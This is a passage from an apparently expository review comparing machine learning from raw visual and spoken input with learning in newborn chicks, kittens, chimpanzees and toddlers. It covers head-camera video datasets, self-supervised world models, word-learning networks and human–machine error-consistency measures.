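Pandey and colleagues also ran a test without labels. They trained a decoder to reconstruct images of the familiar object from the network's codes, then presented both objects and counted the one the system reconstructed more accurately as its choice. It chose correctly 62.1% of the time, clearly above chance but below the chicks, whose average over all 12 viewpoints works out at about 70%. For the 2024 study, the researchers ran a version of this test on four sizes of transformer, and the largest showed no reliable preference for the familiar object.

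The other main objection is that the images came from a simulated agent's movements, not the chicks' own. The agent followed a program that sampled the box thoroughly, and it couldn't see its own wings or feet. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest linking the virtual camera to a real chick's head.

How an agent moves can greatly affect what it learns. In *Computational origins of shape perception*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025) trained transformers in another one-object world, and the networks went from grouping new objects by colour to grouping them by shape. When the researchers limited where the agent could look or move, the networks didn't learn to group by shape. A chick that sat in a corner all week would have had much poorer data than one that explored the same box.

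Before a chick hatches, waves of spontaneous activity spread across its retina, an input that the first twins lacked. In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) trained transformers on up to 160,000 images of simulated waves. The networks' early layers became sensitive to edges and their later layers to shapes, much as in newborn visual systems. So even an animal that hatches in the dark has already had data to learn from. This makes it harder to separate data from inherited structure, because the animal's inherited biology produces the data.

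### Machines that had to act

In the twin studies, a program chose the movements and a labelled readout gave the answers. Pak and colleagues removed both in what they call a newborn embodied Turing test, where a machine had to move around the virtual box by itself and, like a chick, show which object it recognised by going to it.

They tested 312 machines. Each had a small convolutional network for vision and a reinforcement-learning system, which adjusts behaviour to obtain more reward. All the reward came from the machine itself, and it was higher when what the machine saw was new to it.

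| | Chicks | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Imprinted on the object | 100% | 37% |
| Recognised it from new viewpoints | 87% | 5% |

Another 21% of the machines favoured the unfamiliar object, which was the closer match in pixels. The machines also differed widely from one another, much more than the chicks did, although they all had the same architecture and were raised in the same simple box.

A reward for novelty seems poorly suited to making a machine attached to one familiar object, so the objective may explain part of the gap. Garimella, Pak and colleagues (2024), in *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation*, avoided this problem by rewarding machines according to how much of their view the object filled. Nearly all the machines then learned to approach it.

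In their experiment, however, chicks and machines were raised with one object turning in front of one background, and then had to recognise the object against new backgrounds. Only the chicks could do this. The researchers tried larger vision networks, a memory, ten times as much training, and a sensor that responds to change as a retina does. They also tried vision networks that others had already trained on large collections of images. None of these solved the problem.

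This is the cat-and-elephant problem again. The object and the background had always appeared together, so a machine could earn its reward by tracking either. The chicks must have had a bias towards the object, perhaps because it moved and the background didn't. The researchers found that some parts of the pretrained vision networks did separate the object from the background. They suspect the machines had useful features but didn't learn which ones to use. A labelled readout solves that problem for a network, which may be why the twins resembled the chicks so much more than these machines did.

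These results are from 2023 and 2024, and newer learning methods might do better. The machines also had simpler bodies than chicks and never got hungry or cold. All the chick and machine studies come from Wood's group, so replications from other laboratories would be useful.

### Two kittens, one of them walking

The embodied tests changed both the readout and the machine's control over its movements at once. *Movement-produced stimulation in the development of visually guided behavior*, a 1963 paper by the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein, reports an experiment that better isolates the effect of action.

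They used ten pairs of kittens and kept most of them in darkness for their first weeks. Then, for three hours a day, they put each pair inside a cylinder with striped walls. One kitten wore a harness attached to one end of a bar and walked around a central post. The other rode in a small gondola at the opposite end. When the first kitten walked or turned, the apparatus moved the gondola in the same way, so both kittens saw much the same stripes go past, but only one caused the movement.

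The kittens that had walked soon behaved normally. They put out their paws when an experimenter lowered them towards a surface, and blinked when something came at them. Held and Hein also tested the kittens on a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass over a shallow drop on one side and a deep drop on the other. The kittens that had walked stepped down on the shallow side. The kittens from the gondola generally failed the paw and blink tests and showed no preference for either side of the cliff. After two days of moving freely in a lit room, they behaved normally too.

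One criticism is that the passive kittens' experience was misleading as well as restricted. They could move their legs in the gondola, but this had no consistent effect on what they saw, so they may have learned to ignore the connection between movement and sight, or stopped paying attention. In 1970, Hein, Held and a colleague partly addressed this by having each kitten use one eye while walking and the other while riding. The kittens could later guide their movements with the first eye but not the second, which is hard to explain by general inattention. However, the psychologist Richard Walk and colleagues reported in 1988 that kittens that couldn't walk around still learned to avoid the deep side if they had interesting moving things to watch.

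A defender of the sufficiency claim could also reply that the inputs were never the same. Both kittens saw the stripes, but only the walking kitten's brain also received signals about its own movements. If we count those signals as inputs, the experiment shows only that vision alone isn't enough for learning to guide a paw. It also provides little evidence about object recognition. Like the riding kitten, the transformers in the twin studies learned from movements they hadn't chosen, and they still learned to recognise objects.

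### What an animal inherits

Experimenters can separate what an animal inherits from what it learns by giving it inputs that contradict the inherited structure. Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, raised four chicks in a virtual world where an object that went behind one screen always came out from behind the other. Four more chicks grew up in a world where it came out from behind the same screen. Both worlds were equally predictable, and each chick saw thousands of examples.

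The researchers then hid the object and recorded where each chick searched. All eight went mainly to the screen the object had gone behind. A learner that relied only on its experience in the first world should have gone to the other screen. In a separate experiment, eight chicks that had never seen an object being hidden also tended to search in the right place.

The sample was small, with four chicks per world, although each chick's preference was clear. The bias also has limits, since chicks raised with an object that visibly jumps about do worse at finding hidden things. Wood and colleagues suggest that the bias could come from retinal waves before hatching, which move along continuous paths, and that an early critical period then makes it hard to change. So the "inherited" bias may include some learning inside the egg.

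Psychologists have also tried giving an animal a human child's surroundings. In 1931, Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in Gua, a seven-month-old chimpanzee, and raised her for nine months alongside their son Donald, who was a little older. They dressed, fed and cuddled the two alike and gave them the same tests. At first, Gua was ahead of Donald in many physical skills and in responding to spoken requests. But she never said a word, and Donald began to copy her barks for food.

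Gua had spent her first months with her mother, so critics could say that she started too late. Keith and Catherine Hayes took in a chimpanzee called Viki within days of her birth in 1947 and raised her until she died at six. They trained her intensively to speak, at first by shaping her lips with their fingers. She learned about four words, including "mama" and "cup", and could say them only in a hoarse whisper.

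Later researchers thought speech was an unfair test. In 1966, Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching signs to a chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned more than a hundred. This shows that chimpanzees can learn more than the Hayeses' results suggested, though Nim's failure to acquire syntax suggests that switching from speech to signs didn't close the whole gap with humans. In 2016, Tecumseh Fitch and colleagues modelled a macaque's vocal tract and found that it could produce a good range of vowels. At least in monkeys, this makes the brain's control of the voice a more likely explanation for the lack of speech than the shape of the throat, which many scientists had blamed for years in apes.

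The home-raising studies can test the inherited differences between chimpanzees and children only as a group. Their brains, bodies and interests all differ, and any of these differences could account for the results. Their inputs also diverge, because a chimpanzee looks at and does different things from a child, and people respond to it differently.

Viki did learn to copy new actions on request, and she could sort photographs into people and animals. When the Hayeses included a picture of Viki herself, she put it with the people. That is only one picture, but growing up in a human home may have influenced how the chimpanzee grouped things, even though it didn't teach her to talk.

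## Can a machine learn what a toddler learns from a toddler's own video?

Parents can put a small camera on a child's head for an hour or two a week to record egocentric video, which is video from the wearer's viewpoint. Researchers can't control what the child sees the way Wood's group controlled what its chicks saw, by raising them in a white box with one turning object. But they can train a machine on sights and speech the child experienced, and then test what the machine has learned.

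### What the cameras capture

SAYCam, the older of the two main collections, follows three children, known as S, A and Y, between the ages of 6 and 32 months. *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020) reports 221 hours of video for S, 141 for A and 137 for Y. The project encouraged families to record one hour a week at a fixed time and another at a random time (Shi, Cai and Stefanov, 2025, *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?*). This schedule should make the video more typical of the children's lives.

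BabyView is larger and sharper. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) reports 868 hours from 34 children in the 2025 release, slightly more than the figures Lin and colleagues give for the same release. *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (Frank, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used most of the 2026 release, which has 2,701 hours from 51 children.

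Even so, the cameras miss nearly all of a child's waking life. If a young child is awake for about 4,000 hours a year, as Frank and colleagues assume, the recordings from S cover less than 3% of two years of waking life. The 2026 release of BabyView averages only 53 hours per child. Most of it was filmed inside homes, for privacy reasons, and many of the families have high incomes.

Video of a child's hand closing around a cup also leaves out the cup's weight and the child's decision to reach for it. It doesn't show exactly where the child is looking either, though this may matter less than it seems. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (Ramirez, Clerkin and colleagues, 2025) cites eye-tracking studies in which 80% of young children's gaze fell within 20 degrees of the centre of the head-camera image.

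### Filling in the next frame

The most impressive result from these recordings so far is about physical understanding, such as knowing where one object ends and another begins. In April 2026, Aw and colleagues introduced the Zero-shot World Model. "Zero-shot" means it does a task without training on that task or being given examples. A "world model" predicts what would happen if something in a scene changed.

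The model is a neural network that learns from pairs of video frames between 150 and 450 milliseconds apart. The researchers divide each frame into 1,024 small square patches. They give the network the whole first frame and a random 10% of the second, about 102 patches, and it has to fill in the other 922. Training reduces the average squared error over the hidden patches:

loss = average of (predicted pixel − actual pixel)²

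This is self-supervised learning, or learning from raw data without labels, because the video itself supplies the right answers.

The 10% matters because without any of the second frame, the network couldn't determine which way anything had moved. If it received most of the frame, it could fill in the gaps from neighbouring patches and learn little about motion. With one full frame and a few patches of the next, it has to get the appearance of things from the first frame and their movement from the patches. On 100 test clips, revealing ten patches of the second frame reduced the prediction error by 65%, and revealing 10% of the patches reduced it by 90%.

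After training, the researchers use the network to answer questions by changing its input slightly and measuring how its prediction changes. Suppose they want to separate a mug from the table it stands on:

1. They give the network a photograph of the mug and table as the first frame.
2. For the second frame, they supply one patch from the mug's handle, but place it 30 pixels to the right of where it was. They also supply the corners of the photograph, unmoved.
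3. The network predicts everything else. In the videos it trained on, when a handle moved, the rest of the mug moved too and the table usually didn't. So it predicts a picture with the whole mug 30 pixels to the right.
4. The researchers measure how far each point moved between the photograph and the prediction. Points on the mug moved about 30 pixels and points on the table about zero, so any cutoff in between gives the outline of the mug.
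5. They repeat this for eight directions and combine the outlines.

The fixed corners show that the patch didn't move because the camera turned, which would have shifted everything along with the handle. The researchers point out that an animal can already tell whether its head is moving from its inner ear and its own motor commands.

The method doesn't depend on the mug having one colour or texture. It should still treat a mug with a picture of a table printed on it as one object, provided the network has learned that the parts of such an object move together. The machines in Garimella and colleagues' chick study struggled when an object's background changed, whereas this method separates the object from the background by predicting what would move together.

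The researchers use similar tricks to get the other answers. To track a point, they add a small white dot to the first frame, run the network with and without the dot, and find where the two predictions differ. To judge depth, they use a left-eye and a right-eye view as the two frames, since nearer points shift more between the eyes. For simple physics, they show the network where a hand ends up and have it predict what happens to the objects the hand touched.

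### How well it worked

The researchers trained two other kinds of network on the same BabyView video. One was V-JEPA2, which, like the Zero-shot World Model, learns by predicting hidden parts of a video, but predicts a network's internal codes for those parts instead of their pixels. The table compares V-JEPA2 with the larger version of the Zero-shot World Model and with specialist systems, each trained by other researchers on labelled data for a single task.

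| Task | Zero-shot World Model | V-JEPA2, same video | A labelled specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking a point between two frames | 65% | 22% | 63% |
| Judging which of two points is farther away | 89% | 68% | 100% |
| Outlining an object (1 is a perfect overlap) | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Simple physics | 95% | 37% | none available |

Random guessing would score 50% on the depth and physics tests. The depth test used only 103 pairs of points, so small differences in its scores mean little. The smaller version of the model scored 94% on it.

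The physics test used 100 pairs of photographs in which a hand moved one or two objects. In a good prediction, the whole object moved when the hand pulled part of it, or a second object moved when the first one hit it. A prediction counted as correct if it was closer to the real outcome than to the starting picture, which is a fairly lenient standard. On a finer measure, the model captured 93% of the change when a hand moved a single object, but only 74% to 79% when one object supported another.

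The version most directly relevant to the sufficiency claim was trained on video from a single child. It used 132 hours of video, about 12 days of waking life, recorded when the child was between 9 and 30 months old. It did about as well as the full version on most tasks. It again did about as well when the researchers trained it on one pass through the video in order of the child's age, shuffling clips only within periods of up to a day. So the result doesn't depend on showing the network the same scenes many times in random order, which no child can experience.

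The same network still did better when the researchers trained it on more varied video, about 7,000 hours from the internet and research collections. It tracked 74% of points, and its outlines scored 0.61.

### How much of this came from the video?

V-JEPA2 had much the same inputs as the Zero-shot World Model and did far worse, but the models differed in both training objective and readout, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. V-JEPA2 lacks the Zero-shot World Model's special readout, so the researchers had to match its codes between frames to find where a point had gone.

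They also applied this simpler readout to the Zero-shot World Model. Its tracking score fell from 65% to 49% and its depth score from 89% to 82%, both still well above V-JEPA2's. Its outlining score fell to 0.41, only slightly above V-JEPA2's 0.37. So both the objective and the readout contributed to its lead over V-JEPA2. Small changes to the objective also mattered. When the researchers hid 90% of both frames instead of only the second, the smaller version's depth score fell from 94% to 72%.

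The case for the new method is weakest in outlining objects. DINOv3, a self-supervised network that learns from single images, scored 0.48 after training on BabyView with the simpler readout, and 0.52 when given larger pictures. A network can seemingly learn to outline objects from a child's video without imagined nudges.

V-JEPA2 had also learned something from the child's video. A classifier trained on its features with labelled examples chose the right category out of 1,000 for 53% of photographs. The version released by its makers, trained with the same objective on much more video, scored 96% on the physics test that the child-trained version had failed.

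People designed the Zero-shot World Model's readouts, and this is the main limit on its support for the claim that the inputs are enough. Someone had to decide that nudging a patch, holding the corners still and applying a cutoff would reveal an object. Aw and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that evolution may have built similar procedures into the brain, leaving the child to learn the content. This is plausible, since the procedures are short and the same recipe works for several tasks. If so, the child's success depends on these inherited procedures as well as the inputs, which is a weaker claim than that the inputs are enough.

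The study also did not directly compare the model with children. The researchers used the specialist systems as a stand-in, assuming that people would do nearly perfectly on such everyday tasks. They did measure the order in which the model's abilities emerged. It made most of its eventual progress on depth within the first 5% of training, on physics within 9%, and on outlining only after about 70%. They warn against reading this order as a developmental timetable, because some of the tests are harder than others.

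The model works from only two frames, so it can't keep track of an object that goes out of sight, which Wood's newborn chicks could do. It can outline a mug, but it has no category that groups this mug with others, and no word for it.

### Sixty-one hours from one child

In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and three colleagues published *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*. They trained a network on 61 hours of video from S, paired with transcripts of what people said to the child at the time.

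The idea comes from cross-situational learning, a theory of how children learn words. A child who hears "ball" when a ball and a shoe are in view can't tell which one the word means. If she later hears it when a ball and a cup are in view, the ball is the better guess. Over many such moments, she should be able to rule out the wrong guesses.

*On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (Vong and Lake, 2025) describes how the network does this. One part turns a video frame into a code, and another turns an utterance into a code by averaging the codes of its words. Training works much as in the chick studies, except that it links a frame with the speech that went with it instead of with the next image. The visual part had already trained on S's video without words.

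In the test, the network received a word and four frames from S's video and had to pick the frame that matched the word. It was right 61.6% of the time across 22 categories, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, a network trained on a huge number of captioned web pictures, scored only 66.7%, partly because words like "floor" and "hand" also fit many of the wrong frames. On new pictures of 64 kinds of object, the network trained on S's video did only modestly well.

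This was good evidence that a general learner can connect some words to things using one child's experience. But S might have been an unusually good case, and the test frames came from the same set of videos as the training frames. Vong and Lake checked both points, using software to transcribe all of SAYCam. A network trained on a separate set of S's videos scored 57.1% on the original test, and one trained on the original videos with automatic transcripts scored 56.9%, so the overlap hardly mattered.

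The choice of child mattered more. On a new test with 41 categories, the best networks scored 51% for S, 49% for Y and 43% for A. After watching some of A's videos, the researchers suspected that the parents often talked to each other about things that weren't in view. Surprisingly, using about three and a half times as much data from S raised accuracy on the original test only to 63.2%.

Another doubt was that these networks, unlike children, go through their data many times and in shuffled order. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) trained a network on SAYCam in one chronological pass, while letting it replay stored moments from earlier in the stream. This substantially narrowed the gap with ordinary shuffled training. Replay is fair to allow, since people remember things too.

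### When people talk about something else

Lin and colleagues set a harder test in *EgoBabyVLM*. They trained two families of vision-language models, which are networks that handle both pictures and words. CLIP+ learns to match pictures with utterances, much as Vong's network did, and LLaVA learns to produce the words that go with a picture. They used four collections of roughly similar size and tested each model on nouns, adjectives and eight kinds of grammatical construction. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

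| Training data | Alignment score | CLIP+ | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyView | 0.012 | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Head-camera video from adults | 0.017 | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| Instructional videos | 0.193 | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Captioned photographs | 0.916 | 66.5% | 61.9% |

Both families of models scored close to chance after training on the toddlers' video. The test drew its words from each model's training data, so unseen words don't explain the low scores. But it included rare words and grammar, while Vong's test used common things that S had often both seen and heard about. The two results are therefore less contradictory than they look.

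The alignment score measures how much better the real pairs of pictures and words match than random pairs do. To calculate it, the researchers used CLIP to rate how similar each frame was to what someone was saying at that moment. They then shuffled the utterances and rated the new pairs. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distributions of ratings for the real and shuffled pairs, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

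A score of 0.012 doesn't mean that 1.2% of the utterances match the picture. Suppose that a tenth of them match so well that their ratings are higher than any random pair's, and that the other nine-tenths match no better than random pairs. Then the score is:

½ [0.9 log₂(0.9/0.95) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.05)] + ½ log₂(1/0.95) ≈ 0.05

So even a collection with one perfect match in ten would have a very low score. The score also depends on CLIP, which learned from web pictures and may miss a real match in a blurry frame. With a more advanced network, BabyView scored 0.059, still far below the captioned photographs' 0.969.

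To test whether poor alignment caused the poor results, Lin and colleagues mismatched a growing share of the captions. CLIP+'s score fell from 66.5% with none mismatched to 48.8% with all mismatched, which confirms that alignment matters. But when three-quarters of the captions were wrong, CLIP+ still scored 61.2%, well above its score on BabyView. Something else about the toddlers' video must also make it hard to learn from. It could be the blur and clutter, the short utterances, or the repeated footage of the same few rooms.

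### The same words with better vision

Frank and colleagues separated learning to see from learning words. They took networks that had already learned to see, froze them, and trained only the connection between words and pictures, using 2,441 hours of English-language BabyView recordings. Some of the networks had learned to see from about 1.7 billion internet images, and others only from BabyView.

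For each of 60 common objects, the system had to pick the right one of four stock photographs. It scored 81.6% with the best internet-trained vision and far worse with vision trained on BabyView, though still better than chance. The internet-trained networks also did better on a version of the test made from toddlers' video, so their advantage didn't come only from being tested on familiar kinds of photograph. Both kinds of network could sort the original test photographs into categories almost perfectly, so the BabyView networks probably had more trouble picking out the right object in scenes like a messy living room, where the system had to learn the words.

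The 81.6% result shows that the speech and video of toddlers contain enough information to learn many common nouns, but not that a toddler's inputs are enough for this machine, because it learned to see from 1.7 billion pictures that no toddler has seen. At one picture a second, a child would need well over a century of waking life to look at them all. Children must get good vision in some other way. They may inherit part of it, they have far more hours of experience than the cameras record, and they can pick things up and turn them over. Their eyesight also sharpens gradually during infancy, which some researchers have tried to imitate when training models.

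The learning method also matters when the video comes from a single child. Shi and colleagues trained several self-supervised networks on S's recordings, then used a readout trained with labels to identify which of 26 things a frame showed. Accuracy ranged from 45% to 73%. Hiding the regions that fall in the eyes' blind spots during training gave 57%, against 59% for the usual random patches, which the researchers had hoped to improve on. Copying this detail of human eyes therefore made little difference.

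What the machine is supposed to learn matters at least as much. An hour of video at 30 frames a second contains 108,000 frames, and the Zero-shot World Model can learn something about motion from almost any two that are close together. Frank and colleagues count about 700 utterances an hour in BabyView and estimate that 10% to 16% of them refer to something in view. That leaves roughly 70 to 110 utterances an hour that are useful for learning words, spread over everything people talk about. *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (2025), an earlier analysis of speech from 19 BabyView families, also found that speech rarely matched what was in view. A child can learn how mugs move by watching them, but she has to learn from other people's speech that they are called "mugs" in English.

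The models learn mostly from those few useful moments. When Frank and colleagues trained their best system only on utterances that referred to something visible, its score rose from 81.6% to 88.8%. Training it only on the remaining utterances lowered the score dramatically. A commercial AI model had chosen the useful utterances by examining each frame and transcript. A toddler may do some of this filtering herself by following a parent's gaze or pointing finger, and toddlers who are more sensitive to such cues tend to learn words faster. The matching networks have no comparable way to work out what a speaker means. Lin and colleagues list social cues and the effects of a child's actions among the things their own models lack.

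The machines also improve differently from children. They learn a few words from small amounts of data and then improve gradually. Children know few of the test words at their first birthday, although by then they have been awake for longer than the recordings last. During their second year, they improve much faster than the machines do. Frank and colleagues speculate that the reasons might include better memory and attention as well as social understanding. Part of the speedup seems to come from a change in the learner, which a network with a fixed visual system and a fixed way of learning can't reproduce, even if it has every word the child heard.

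### One cup, many views

Another possible explanation is that children's experience comes in a particularly helpful form. Engineers usually want a training set with many different examples of each thing, but a baby sees the same few over and over. Ramirez and colleagues recall a diary study of a boy whose experience of "duck" consisted mostly of a toy mallard, a soap dish and a Donald Duck sweet dispenser.

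They measured this pattern in head-camera images from 87 mealtimes, recorded by 14 infants aged 7 to 11 months. For eight categories, including cups, spoons and chairs, they counted how often each individual object appeared. On average, a single object accounted for 48% of an infant's views of its category, and the top three accounted for 78%. But views of the same object varied a lot, since a cup may be upright in one image and lying half hidden on the floor in another. The images therefore formed a "lumpy" collection, with clusters of very similar images and some links between the clusters.

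The researchers then built small artificial training sets with and without this pattern, using pictures of animal faces and computer models of objects. The sets had the same number of images, but the lumpy ones showed a few individuals many times, while the uniform ones showed every individual equally often. The researchers trained three networks from scratch on labelled images and tested them on individuals that weren't in the training set. Every network did slightly better with the lumpy sets, for both kinds of picture.

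Ramirez and colleagues suggest that learning how one cup can change in appearance teaches a learner something about how other cups can differ. That would help explain how infants recognise new cups after getting to know so few. But the advantage was small, and the networks had labels for every image. Nobody has yet tested the idea by changing which objects infants see and measuring what they learn.

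Lumpiness may not explain much of the gap between children and machines, because video from a child's head is presumably lumpy already, and networks trained on it still have trouble. Frank and colleagues also found no meaningful difference between training on data from one or a few children and training on the same amount of data from many. If repeated views of a cup help infants more than they help these networks, it may be because infants are better at recognising that the cup on the floor is the one they drank from a minute ago.

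## If a machine scores as well as people, does it make the same mistakes?

Most tests of networks trained on toddlers' video measured how often the network was right, which shows its competence but not its strategy. Comparing the network's mistakes with people's is one way to look for a difference in strategy.

Suppose a person and a machine each label 80 out of 100 pictures correctly. They could have mislabeled the same 20 pictures or two entirely different sets of 20. Mislabeling the same pictures suggests that they may rely on similar features, while mislabeling different ones suggests that they don't, unless the mistakes are random slips that neither would repeat.

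### Error consistency

Error consistency measures how far two systems are right and wrong on the same items, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. The vision researchers Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann proposed it in 2020, using a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of items that both systems get right or both get wrong. Chance agreement is what two systems with these accuracies would reach if their mistakes were unrelated. Two systems at 80% would both be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the pictures and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so chance agreement is 68%. Kappa then depends on how many mistakes they share:

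| Both wrong | Both right | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pictures | 80 pictures | 100% | 1 |
| 10 pictures | 70 pictures | 80% | 0.38 |
| 4 pictures | 64 pictures | 68% | 0 |
| 0 pictures | 60 pictures | 60% | −0.25 |

Both systems score 80% in every row. If two such systems agree on 80% of pictures, most of that agreement comes from both being right most of the time, so it doesn't mean they are very alike.

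Kappa is reliable only if the test is fairly hard. If both systems score 99 out of 100, kappa is 1 when they fail on the same picture and about −0.01 when they fail on different ones, so a single picture determines the result.

### Will the two objects touch?

*Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, September 2026) compared people with three networks on 1,200 simulated videos of objects that fall, roll and collide. The viewer sees about a second and a half of each video and predicts whether two particular objects will touch. About 100 people had judged each video for an earlier project.

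The most accurate network was V-JEPA2, the same kind of video network that did poorly when Aw and colleagues trained it on toddlers' recordings. Li and colleagues froze it and trained eight readouts, each from a different random starting point, to answer yes or no using about 8,000 labelled clips. They took the majority vote as the network's answer.

People averaged 74.2% and V-JEPA2 averaged 73.2%, but the network's majority vote differed from the human majority vote on 26.4% of the clips. Two random groups of the human raters had different majority votes on only 4.8%. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.91 between groups of people and 0.48 between people and V-JEPA2.

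The close match in average accuracy came from large differences that cancelled out:

| Kind of scene | People | V-JEPA2 |
|---|---|---|
| Linked objects | 63.8% | 75.6% |
| Containers | 76.0% | 80.8% |
| Towers | 75.5% | 80.3% |
| Collisions | 80.3% | 83.8% |
| Dropped objects | 74.0% | 69.7% |
| Cloth | 67.7% | 60.9% |
| Dominoes | 68.7% | 58.2% |
| Rolling and sliding | 87.7% | 75.9% |

Li and colleagues suggest that the networks do well when the layout of a scene reveals the answer, while people do better when they have to work out a chain of future events, perhaps by imagining it. Dominoes fit this explanation well. The evidence from rolling and sliding is weaker, because some of those clips involve ledges, and their results may depend on how the simulator drew the scene. The researchers therefore claim a gap between people and networks on rolling and sliding only for this set of clips.

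Layout explains the results for linked objects less well. DINOv2, one of the other networks, processes each frame as a separate picture, and it scored 15 points below V-JEPA2 on these scenes. If layout were enough, DINOv2 should have done better.

More direct support comes from the clips in which the object was already touching its target when the video stopped. V-JEPA2's answers differed from people's on 10.5% of these, compared with 26.8% of the clips that required a prediction. But there were only about 38 such clips, and they were presumably easier in other ways too.

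V-JEPA2 also scored much better than people on the clips that people found hardest, by 50.4% to 30.7%. But these clips were chosen because most people got them wrong, and the network did about as well as guessing, which would score 50%. People who were merely unsure would also have scored about 50%, so something in these scenes misled people, and it didn't mislead the network in the same way.

### What do 0.91 and 0.48 compare?

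Li and colleagues calculated these kappas from yes-or-no answers, whereas error consistency is calculated from right-or-wrong marks. Observed agreement is the same either way, because with only two possible answers, two wrong answers must match. But chance agreement is about 49% for the answers and about 61% for the marks. Calculated from the marks, the kappas would be roughly 0.87 between groups of people and 0.32 between people and the network, if the majority votes are about as accurate as the averages. A crowd is probably more accurate than its average member, which would lower both figures a little but still leave a large gap between them.

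The use of majority votes matters more. Suppose 70% of people would answer "yes" to a clip. Two people picked at random would agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), but two groups of 50 would almost always both have a majority for "yes". So the 0.91 shows that the crowd's opinion is stable, not that any two people are that much alike. To test whether V-JEPA2 could pass for one more person, we should compare its agreement with the crowd to a single person's. A single person's agreement is probably well below 0.91, though it could still be well above 0.48.

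The eight runs share one frozen network and differ only in their readouts, whereas human raters differ in eyesight, attention and experience. The kappa of 0.80 between groups of runs therefore reflects only variation in the readouts, and can't show how much independently trained networks would differ.

The three networks are a better sample of machines, and they agreed with one another about as often as V-JEPA2 agreed with people. Their majority votes matched on 72% to 77% of clips, while V-JEPA2 matched people on 73.6%. But the networks shared more mistakes with each other than with people. When at least one of two networks got a clip wrong, both did 41% of the time on average, compared with 26% for a network and people. Some of that difference arises because the other two networks were less accurate, at 67% to 68%, and systems that make more mistakes share more of them by chance.

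The researchers' evidence about strategy is indirect. They listed 37 physical properties of each clip, such as the speed of the objects and the number of distractors, and fitted a formula for each system that used these properties to predict whether it would be right. They then compared the formulas' weights. The networks' weights resembled one another, with similarities of 0.60 to 0.75 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, but their similarity to the human weights was only 0.27 to 0.34. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these are correlations. Two systems could both do worse when a scene contains distractors, one because it mistakes a distractor for the target and the other because it loses track of the target.

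Properties visible in the clip did not predict where people and networks disagreed, but events after the clip ended somewhat did. That fits the idea that people imagine the future and the networks don't. However, the later events also determine the correct answer, so they could predict disagreement for other reasons.

### Distorted pictures

Heavily distorted photographs produce plenty of mistakes to compare. Networks trained on pictures from the web have already seen ordinary blur and noise, so *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduced six stranger distortions. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of small pictures, another covers it with stickers, and a third alters its brightness in a checkerboard pattern. Nineteen people had 2.5 seconds to look at each picture and 2 more seconds to choose one of 16 categories, such as dog, boat or chair. The researchers tested 58 networks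 on the same categories.

The best networks roughly matched the best people on three of the distortions, including the mosaic, and did far better on the other three, including stickers and the checkerboard. Comparing only the best of each group favors the networks, because there were three times as many networks as people. Even so, this is a big change from a few years earlier, when people easily beat the best networks on distorted pictures.

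The networks' mistakes had not become more humanlike. Error consistency between people and networks ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as earlier researchers had found for older, much less accurate networks.

The pictures also contained information the networks weren't using. Training one large network on more than 336,000 pictures with the same distortions raised its accuracy from 45% to 81% on mosaics and from 25% to 67% on stickers. The researchers suspect that it relied on features people wouldn't use. If so, more training on the right inputs can make a machine more competent while making its strategy less like a person's.

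A kappa of 0.4 is hard to interpret without knowing how consistent people are with each other. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, March 2026) supplies this baseline for an older collection of distorted pictures. The collection has 65 combinations of distortion type and strength, with four people for each. The researchers sorted the combinations by how much they lowered human accuracy and set aside those so severe that people were only guessing, since guessing leaves no human pattern of mistakes for a machine to match.

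For almost every model, people's mistakes matched other people's more closely than they matched the model's. Vision-language models came closest to people overall. Vision transformers were usually more accurate than convolutional networks on clear pictures, but their mistakes were less humanlike under moderate distortion and more humanlike under severe distortion. So no single score can describe how humanlike a network's mistakes are on every kind of picture.

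Xu and colleagues also checked whether two systems that both got a picture wrong chose the same wrong category. With moderate distortions, several models came close to the human level on this measure. This suggests that people and machines use some of the same features, so a blurred cat may look like a dog to both.

Four people per condition is a small sample. The models were mostly several years old, so newer ones might make mistakes more like people's. People's mistakes could resemble each other because people have similar eyes, similar brains or fairly similar experience.

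### Questions that most people find easy

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 recent AI models on simple questions that are less artificial than the mosaics and stickers, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions come in 136 groups of four close variants.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% on a stricter measure, which is how often a model would get all four variants right four times each, for 16 correct answers in a row.

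A model that failed at random 3% of the time would answer 16 questions in a row correctly only 61% of the time. The real models did better than that because their failures clustered on particular questions, often the same ones for different models. In one group of four variants about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and there were very few failures on the other three.

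These scores don't show that people are more reliable, because nobody tested whether people could get 16 answers right in a row. Four people each tried one question from each group once, and they were right 90.8% of the time, which is below the best models' score on a single try. Even that figure is slightly too high, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least three of the four had answered correctly.

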